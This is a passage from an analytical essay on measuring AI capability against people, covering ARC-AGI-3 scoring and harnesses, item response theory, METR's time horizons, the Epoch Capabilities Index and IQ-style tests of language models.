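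The second system is the only one of the last three that won the game, and it has the lowest score. Most people would say that it had learned the game, though slowly. Reporting the share of games won alongside the efficiency score would distinguish systems that win slowly from those that don't win.

The score also measures learning imperfectly because it combines the moves a player makes to explore with the moves needed to carry out a plan. For example, a person might use 10 extra moves to find out how a level works, and a machine 30. If the shortest solution takes 40 moves, they take 50 and 70 moves in total, and the machine scores (50/70)² ≈ 51 percent. If the shortest solution takes only 5 moves, the machine scores (15/35)² ≈ 18 percent, even though the difference in learning is the same. ARC Prize already estimates the shortest solutions, so it could subtract their lengths from both players'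 totals, which would give the machine (10/30)² ≈ 11 percent in both cases.

### Moving the baseline

At launch, the human baseline for a level was the second-best player's number of moves. ARC Prize soon changed it to the median among players who completed the level (the slower of the middle two if their number is even). It had found a level where players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess made the minimum number of moves impossible. One lucky player could set a baseline that others couldn't reach by reasoning well.

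ARC Prize raised the cap from 100 to 115 percent at the same time. Under the old cap, a player could beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100 percent, because the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one. The new cap lets them do so to a limited extent, since a system reaches it with only about 7 percent fewer moves than the baseline.

ARC Prize put the combined effect of these changes at about half a percentage point. The effect can be much larger for a system that plays about as well as people. Suppose ten players complete a level in 12, 14, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 40 and 60 moves. A system that takes 25 moves would have scored (14/25)² ≈ 31 percent against the second-best player but scores 100 percent against the median.

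The median is the better choice for a human baseline, but it still leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so the term "median human" understates the standard on hard levels. Only two of the 14 people who tried bp35 completed its last level, and the baseline for that level comes from them. A system that matches the slower of the two has done better than the other 12.

That also explains why the average person scores well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the records are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. The technical report's abstract says people can solve 100 percent of the games while the best AI systems score below 1 percent. These figures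 can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of games that at least two people won and the second is an efficiency score. The gap in March 2026 was very large by any measure, but 48 percent would have been a fairer figure for people.

### From under 1 percent to 100 in eight months

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. The scores below are for the semi-private games and come from the technical report, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal:

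| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent came from different harnesses, but many people compared them when Astra came out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and notes that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, an eightfold increase in two months.

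With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more moves than people even after they began to win. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which leading models that understand a game play it about as efficiently as people. Astra kept compact notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its next planned moves.

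By other measures of cost, people are still ahead. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its participants as little as $115 for a session of nine games, or $12.78 per attempt. If they won 42 percent of attempts, as they did on the public games, each win cost:

12.78 / 0.42 + 5 ≈ $35

That makes people about ten times cheaper. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to run a human brain would cost 0.067 cents per game, about 1/19,000 of what people are paid. None of these figures is wrong, and they show how much the objection about costs matters in practice. Astra learns efficiently when measured by experience, because it needs fewer moves than people, but not when measured by money.

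The score also ignores thinking time. A model can reason at length before each move without losing points, while the people had about ten minutes per game. The people also had no reason to save moves, since their bonus depended on winning. Paying people more for using fewer moves might set a harder baseline.

### What the harness gap shows

In July, OpenAI had investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score and found the likely reason for the gap between the harnesses. The official harness kept the model's earlier moves and some brief notes but deleted its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as much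 output.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when ARC Prize turned its reasoning effort off, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort on the standard harness. On the games solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

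ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. The notes can hold everything a player needs, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2 percent shows that a model can do well with good notes. But the standard harness partly tests how well a model decides what to write down. Participants in the human study didn't forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

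A drawback of the adapter is that the hidden reasoning stays with the company that made the model, so ARC Prize can't read it. The technical report acknowledges that a model might use tools on the company's servers without the testers knowing. People in the study had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness and loses by 2 points with the adapters. Researchers who claim that one model learns faster than another therefore need to name the harness.

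The adapter works for any long task, but other harnesses contain strategies for these specific games. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of the game tr87. On bp35, the model scored 0 with and without it. The tr87 result shows that the model could read the grid, which it receives as numbers instead of a picture. But much of the intelligence behind such a result may come from the people who designed the harness.

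ARC Prize itself published a program that wins all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made, without learning anything. For this reason, ARC Prize doesn't count results on the public games as official scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The harness scored about 99 percent with two Claude models. However, games on which the first model scored below 80 went to the second model, and the higher score counted, whereas the people in ARC Prize's study had only one attempt.

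Scores on private games are harder to interpret when they come from systems built for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the Kaggle competition that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. It used a freely available language model, which kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. The model's weights did not change on the test games, so it had to learn each game during play. But Frieder chose the tools, the prompts and some of the training with this kind of game in mind, and attributes the result to many such choices together. The score therefore shows what a small model can do with expert preparation, and doesn't establish how well a general-purpose model would do without any.

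### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score has almost no room left to improve. ARC Prize agrees, but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it warned at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The test's games all share one format, and each has fixed rules and a definite way to win. Much of what people learn, such as how to manage a team, has neither fixed rules nor a definite way to win.

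ARC Prize's two statements about AGI are consistent, although the second can look like moving the goalposts. In April, when models scored under 1 percent, it released its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Now that models score 100 percent, it says that the result doesn't settle whether they are AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn one kind of game that people can learn doesn't meet this definition, but a system that can learn it might still be unable to learn other skills as efficiently as people do.

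Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. A company could have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that a checker confirms. The model's skill would then come from extra training data, as Chollet described. ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder, since most of its games are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. But a company could still generate large numbers of wordless grid games, and no one could tell from the scores alone whether it had.

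Giving the same models a different kind of unfamiliar task, with its own human baseline, would help settle this. A model that had become a better learner should do well on it too, while one that had practised on grid games should do much worse. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether systems can invent new ideas. That would change the ability being tested as well as the format, so a low score could mean that a model learns poorly or that it learns well but isn't inventive. It may also be harder to find ordinary people who can solve every task, because most people learn new games far more often than they invent something new.

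## Placing people, machines and tasks on one scale

A score of 50 percent on ARC-AGI-4 won't mean the same as 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3, because a percentage depends on the difficulty of the items as well as the ability of the test-taker. Item response theory estimates the two separately. Psychologists developed it for exams where people may answer different questions, and AI researchers now use versions of it to compare systems that took different tests. It also inspired the ability scores for the ADeLe battery.

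### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter model gives the chance that a test-taker gets an item right:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and exp(*x*) means e^*x*. An item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly, so difficulty and ability share one scale. Its discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply that chance rises as ability passes *b*.

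The scale has no natural zero or unit. Psychologists usually set the average of the reference population to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. For an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, a person of average ability and a person two standard deviations above average have these chances:

θ = 0: 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) ≈ 0.18

θ = 2: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 0.38 and 0.62. The difficulty would be the same, but a right answer would be much weaker evidence of the test-taker's ability.

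Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make a table of right and wrong answers most probable. It has to estimate them together because judging how hard an item is depends on knowing how able the people who answered it are, and vice versa.

### What the model adds to a percentage

Suppose Ana gets 73 percent on a set of easy items (difficulty −1) and Ben gets 50 percent on a set of hard ones (difficulty 1), all with a discrimination of 1. Solving the formula for ability gives:

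Ana: θ = −1 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0

Ben: θ = 1 + ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 1

Ben is one standard deviation ahead, although his percentage is 23 points lower. This comparison works only if something links the two sets of items, such as a few shared items or some people who took both. Without a link, nobody could tell whether Ben's percentage was lower because his items were harder or because he was less able.

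The model also helps identify weak items. If an item's discrimination is 0.1, a person one standard deviation below its difficulty gets it right 47.5 percent of the time and a person one standard deviation above it 52.5 percent, so the item is nearly useless. A negative discrimination means that more able people do worse on the item, often because the answer key is wrong. Comparing the highest and lowest scorers can reveal the same faults, but only if everyone took the same items.

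Adaptive tests use the model to save time. The computer starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the person's ability after each answer, and picks the next item to suit. One answer contributes *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) units of what statisticians call information, which is largest when the person has an even chance. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With 20 well-matched items and a discrimination of 1.5, that is:

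1 / √(20 × 1.5² × 0.25) ≈ 0.30

On the IQ scale, 0.30 is about 4.5 points. If the person had a 95 percent chance of getting each item right, it would take about 105 items to reach the same precision.

Shorter tests would help with machines too, since they cost less to run and expose fewer private items. But an adaptive test assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every test-taker. If a model fails an item that is easy for people, the test will give it even easier ones, and may never show that the model can solve the hardest items.

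### When people and machines find different things hard

Two invented items show the problem:

| Item | People who succeed | Models that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers without paper or tools | 5% | 98% |
| Count the mugs with no steam in a picture | 95% | 60% |

With a discrimination of 1, the difference in difficulty between two items is the difference in their log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The two groups give these values for how much harder multiplication is than counting mugs:

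People: ln(0.95 / 0.05) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 5.9

Models: ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ −3.5

Multiplication is much harder than the other item for people but much easier for models. Assigning the models a higher ability doesn't explain this reversal, because it raises their chances of success on both items.

A program that must assign each item a single difficulty will produce a compromise between the two groups. If it treats each group as having a single ability and weights the groups equally, its best fit predicts that people succeed on 34 percent of the multiplications and 66 percent of the mugs, and that models succeed on 69 percent of the multiplications and 89 percent of the mugs. Each of these predictions is off by 29 percentage points.

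Letting discrimination vary between items can make things worse. In a longer test on which the models scored higher overall, counting mugs would look like an item that more able test-takers fail. It would get a negative discrimination, and testers usually drop such items, although an AGI suite needs them.

Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and it is a failure of measurement invariance. One way around it is to let one group define the difficulties and then measure the other group against them. METR uses people's times to define difficulty, while Epoch AI uses AI systems' scores. (Demand rubrics use neither, since annotators rate what the item requires.)

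### METR's scale of human time

METR, a research nonprofit, measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came mainly from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were research engineering problems rated at eight hours each. The other 66, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, took people seconds.

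To time the HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems, with their screens and voices recorded. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.

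Across all 170 tasks, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. HCAST and the eight-hour problems accounted for 558 of the attempts, of which 286 succeeded. Researchers had to estimate the time for 21 HCAST tasks.

Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the system's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the two-parameter formula with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, except that each AI system, rather than each item, has its own steepness. The difficulty comes from timing people, so the AI systems' answers don't affect it. Taking the logarithm makes each doubling of time an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from 10 hours to 20.

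The horizon *h* is the task length at which the system has a 50 percent chance of success, because the exponent is zero when *t* = *h*. A hypothetical system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

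A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

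In 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported horizons ranging from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the older rate and 10 at the newer one.

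Some of that acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an earlier change from 170 tasks to 228. With mostly the same AI models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Doubts about the human times

The longest tasks have the least human data because timing people on them is expensive. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If people were paid $100 an hour, timing four of them on a 27-hour task would cost $10,800.

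In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) examined the resulting errors and found that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about three times the task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within four times. The largest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks labelled longest are probably shorter than their labels. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

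Another criticism is that METR's time horizons may instead be too short. METR drops failed attempts, which were nearly half of those on the longer tasks. If slow workers tend to give up, the remaining times underestimate how long the tasks take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR defends dropping them on the grounds that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to machines. Some lacked expertise or perhaps got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early to try another task.

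The same failures explain why the human professionals had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours when it was calculated as it was for AI systems, even though people could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues, who made the calculation, consider this figure artificially low, and they are probably right. But it means a time horizon alone doesn't show whether a system outperforms people. That requires a direct comparison, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

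The times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues gave several real problems from METR's own code to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. In one case a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A one-hour horizon in contractors' time might therefore be 3 to 12 minutes in maintainers' time. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of its tasks as work for a new hire or freelancer. In the small amount of data available, the AI systems' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which fits that advice.

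METR's broader reply is that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If every horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would be the same, and any given horizon would arrive 3.3 doublings later, or one year at 3.6 months per doubling. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and neither METR nor ErnestScribbler can exclude one. The reply is also more useful to forecasters than to people judging whether a system is AGI now, who need to know the current horizon as well as the trend.

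### Doubts about the task mix

Most of the tasks are software work, and horizons for other kinds of work can be far shorter. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. An AGI suite would need a separate horizon for each kind of work, because averaging 27 hours with two minutes would produce a figure that describes neither kind.

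Human time may not measure how difficult some kinds of work are for machines. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that machines can struggle with simple spatial or physical reasoning but quickly finish some tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Human time works fairly well as a measure on METR's original tasks, where its logarithm accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' average success. But when METR tested models on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to their success.

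Even on software tasks, difficulty for AI systems doesn't rise uniformly with the time humans take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The relationship could also be uneven for longer tasks, so a gain from 27 hours to 270 may not be comparable with either.

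A few tasks can also change the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for leading models, and that most were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train for. METR's data partly support the worry about small numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR removed the tasks with public solutions, mainly because of a handful of research engineering problems. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those problems, and METR thinks the model is just good at that type. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

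Better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50 percent at a longer task length. Reporting the success rate for each range of task lengths next to the horizon would let readers spot this.

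METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A computer can score them, their environment changes only when the AI system acts, and they involve no coworkers. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are hard to place on a scale of human time because giving someone twice as long may not produce a better idea.

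### A scale without people

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses no human data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* describes the method, which treats each benchmark as a single test item. It uses AI models' scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. It can compare two models that never took the same test by using other models whose tests overlap with theirs. This is useful because old models score almost nothing on new benchmarks and new models get nearly full marks on old ones.

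The raw scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes two points. According to *Frontier Lag (2026)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If their raw capabilities were 1.0 and 2.0, a model with a raw capability of 2.8 would get:

130 + 20 × (2.8 − 1.0) = 166

Lee reports that score for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Lee also gives separate scores, which show a reversal that the single total does not. Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167.

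The index measures how far Astra is ahead of GPT-5, relative to the gap between the two fixed points. Its scores look like IQs, but 100 isn't the human average and Astra's 166 doesn't rank it against people. The index can't show whether either model is above the median adult, or whether a benchmark that is hard for models is easy for people. Tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark don't affect the scores.

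Tests against a human standard can therefore give very different results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Converting the index into human time doesn't solve the problem either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from index scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The mismatch could come from the conversion, from METR's tidier tasks, or from differences in how the companies measured human time, so it doesn't show which scale is wrong.

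To put people on the index, Epoch would have to test them on the same benchmarks as the models. Their scores would be meaningful only if the order of difficulty of those benchmarks were roughly the same for people as for models.

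## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

The items that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for machines, so a machine's score on a human test is difficult to interpret. The machine may score high without the ability that the test measures in people, or score low despite having it.

### Equal ability, equal chances

A test works the same way in two groups if it has measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers of equal ability have the same chance on each item, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal definition that psychologists use. For an item marked right or wrong, with θ again standing for ability, it amounts to:

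P(correct | θ, machine) = P(correct | θ, person)

The vertical bar means "given", and the equation has to hold at every level of ability. If it does, a machine and a person with the same ability have the same chance of success.

Digit span, a standard test of human working memory, may not measure working memory in a language model. An examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person repeats them. The person has to hold the digits in mind because the sound is gone, and most people can't manage nine. A language model receives the digits as text in its context window, and they are still there when it answers, so it can copy them as a person could copy a phone number from a sheet of paper.

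To check the equation, testers would need a person and a model whose working memory is equally good by some other measure. Suppose both correctly track a coin under shuffled cups half the time, without notes or written steps. If the person repeats nine digits correctly 20 percent of the time and the model does so every time, digit span is not invariant between them.

Psychologists usually treat a test score as a starting value, plus a loading multiplied by ability, plus some error. They also use a weaker condition, which requires only that the loadings match across groups. Suppose people score 50 + 10θ on a test, where θ is ability and 0 is the human average, while models score 70 + 10θ because they can reread the question. The loading is 10 in both groups, so the test ranks people correctly among people and models among models. But a person with an ability of 1 and a model with an ability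 of −1 both score 60. Comparing models with people therefore requires the starting values to match as well.

### From a high IQ to high intelligence

Headlines about a model's IQ usually depend on an argument like this:

1. A model gets a score on an intelligence test that would give a person an IQ of 145.
2. A person with an IQ of 145 is almost certainly highly intelligent.
3. The test measures the same ability in the model as in people. (This premise needs measurement invariance.)
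4. The model is therefore highly intelligent.
5. It will therefore do well at other tasks that require intelligence.

Psychologists have decades of evidence about what a test score means in a person, but that evidence doesn't show that the test measures the same ability in a model. If the test doesn't, the model's score shows only that the model can do the items on the test.

AGI is defined by what a system can do, so if a test item is a task that matters in itself, such as summarising a report, success counts however the model achieves it. Repeating nine digits is rarely useful in itself, and psychologists use digit span because it indicates something about a person's memory. A suite needs invariance, meaning that its items measure the same ability in machines as in people, to the extent that it uses them to infer an ability rather than to sample the work itself.

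The last step, from reasoning to success at work, also needs separate evidence. Even if a test measured reasoning equally well in people and machines, reasoning might contribute less to a machine's success, for example because the machine forgets its instructions halfway through the day.

### Language models take an adult intelligence test

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten language models parts of the WAIS-IV, a widely used intelligence test for adults. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers, and the team converted the scores with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Six of the models could take in images and so could attempt the visual subtests. These are four of the ten, on the same scale as IQ:

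| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | – |

None of these models is current, but their scores are still useful as evidence about the test. The six models with visual scores did 64 to 89 points better on verbal comprehension than on perceptual reasoning. Only about one person in 500 in the norming sample had a gap that large.

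Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on devices, had an even odder profile, scoring at the 99.9th percentile for general knowledge and the 0.1th percentile for explaining how two things are alike. It repeated nine digits forwards, which 17.5 percent of people in the age group can do, but it couldn't reverse more than three, which nearly everyone can do. A long digit span is a fairly good sign that a person can manipulate digits as well as store them, but it wasn't for Nano.

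All ten models repeated nine digits, the longest string in the test, so digit span didn't distinguish the best model from the worst. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that converting spoken items to text helped the models on some subtests, because they could refer to the whole text while answering. Other details put the models at a disadvantage, such as spoken instructions like "Listen" that the team left in the prompts. Some models replied that they couldn't hear, or that they were listening.

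The low visual scores are also ambiguous, because a model that can't make out the shapes in a pattern puzzle will fail it however well it reasons, just as a short-sighted person would without glasses. An examiner would notice that the person needed glasses, but the test norms don't correct for a model's poor vision.

The 2024 study doesn't give any model an overall IQ. The WAIS-IV requires a processing speed score to calculate one, and the team found no way to give the processing speed subtests to a model while following the test's procedure. An IQ based on the verbal and memory subtests would have put several models above 99 percent of people, while one based on the visual subtests would have put most of them in the bottom 1 percent.

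### A harder test, normed on machines

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, the 2026 follow-up by Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, reports WAIS-IV scores only for models from 2024. For newer models, the team wrote the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 items in nine subtests modelled largely on those of the WAIS-IV. They gave it to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and to several OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4.

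The digit strings in this test are up to 1,600 digits long, and Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro got every item right on all four working memory subtests. Each item prints the string, and the model then picks which of four options matches it as printed, in reverse or in sorted order. A patient person with the page in front of them could also find the match, whatever the string's length. Longer strings make the test harder for a model, but they don't make it a test of working memory in the human sense.

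The vocabulary subtest provides more evidence about invariance. Rare words are harder for people than common ones, so the team chose mostly rare words to make the test difficult. This didn't make it harder for the models, which did about equally well on rare and common words. That suggests rarity doesn't make a word hard for a model as it does for a person. But the models scored 96 to 99 percent, which left little room for a difference, so the evidence is limited.

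One pair of subtests has a design worth copying in any suite. Both use puzzles about balancing scales, built on the same kinds of equations, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures. If a model solves the word puzzles but fails the picture puzzles, the problem is probably visual perception rather than algebra. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 percent on the word version and 69 percent on the picture version.

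Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models have an architectural bias towards language, and that scaling alone may not overcome it. Their newest results don't fit this conclusion well, because they show that visual skills also developed, though later than verbal ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97 percent on the puzzles in both forms. On two tasks where they describe progress as largely stagnant, scores rose between 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, from 29 to 80 percent on completing patterns and from 53 to 80 percent on finding what is missing from a picture.

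The test has no human data, so a score of 80 percent can't be compared with people's scores. The team norms its scores on other models' results, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference. An "AIQ" score can therefore show only how one model compares with another, although the name suggests a comparison with IQ.

### What "IQ of AI" charts control for

Popular charts that rank models by IQ usually use a much narrower test than the WAIS-IV. The website Tracking AI, for example, gives models an online test from Mensa Norway that consists entirely of pattern puzzles. It also uses a second set of puzzles that has never been online.

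Such a chart does control for some things. Every model gets the same items, averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck, and a private set of puzzles guards against contamination.

But the charts include no check for measurement invariance. They convert the number of right answers to an IQ with a table made for people, and the people who take a free online test may not resemble the general population. A single kind of puzzle also can't replace a full battery for a machine, although it does so fairly well for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. And if the testers describe the puzzles in words for models that can't see, they have already done the visual part of the task.

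Developers can also write the solution to a known type of puzzle into a program. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* traces this practice back to ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s.

### Looking for a general factor

We can infer a lot about a person from one kind of puzzle because of the general factor, g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores on a varied set of tests. If AI models had a general factor too, a model's high score on one test would be better evidence that it would do well on the others.

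Several researchers have looked for one by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They include Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Their main results were:

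| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | Factor analysis with correlated factors | Three factors, with 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning | Factor analysis with a general factor and one narrower factor | General factor with 66 percent of the variation |
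| Kearns | Models on a public leaderboard | 19 language and reasoning tasks | Factor analysis | Largest factor with 72 percent of the variation that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding | Principal component analysis | First component with 90 percent of the variation |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Kearns's 72 percent leaves out variation specific to one test, while Ilić and Gignac's 66 percent is a share of all the variation. Krakauer used principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation, including errors. With only 19 models and five tests, the first component would be sizeable even if the tests had nothing in common. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, it exceeded 41 percent one time in 20, which is still far below the 90 percent found in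 the real scores.

In all four studies, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 among the 29 models in Burnell, Hao and colleagues' study and 0.73 among the 591 in Ilić and Gignac's, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

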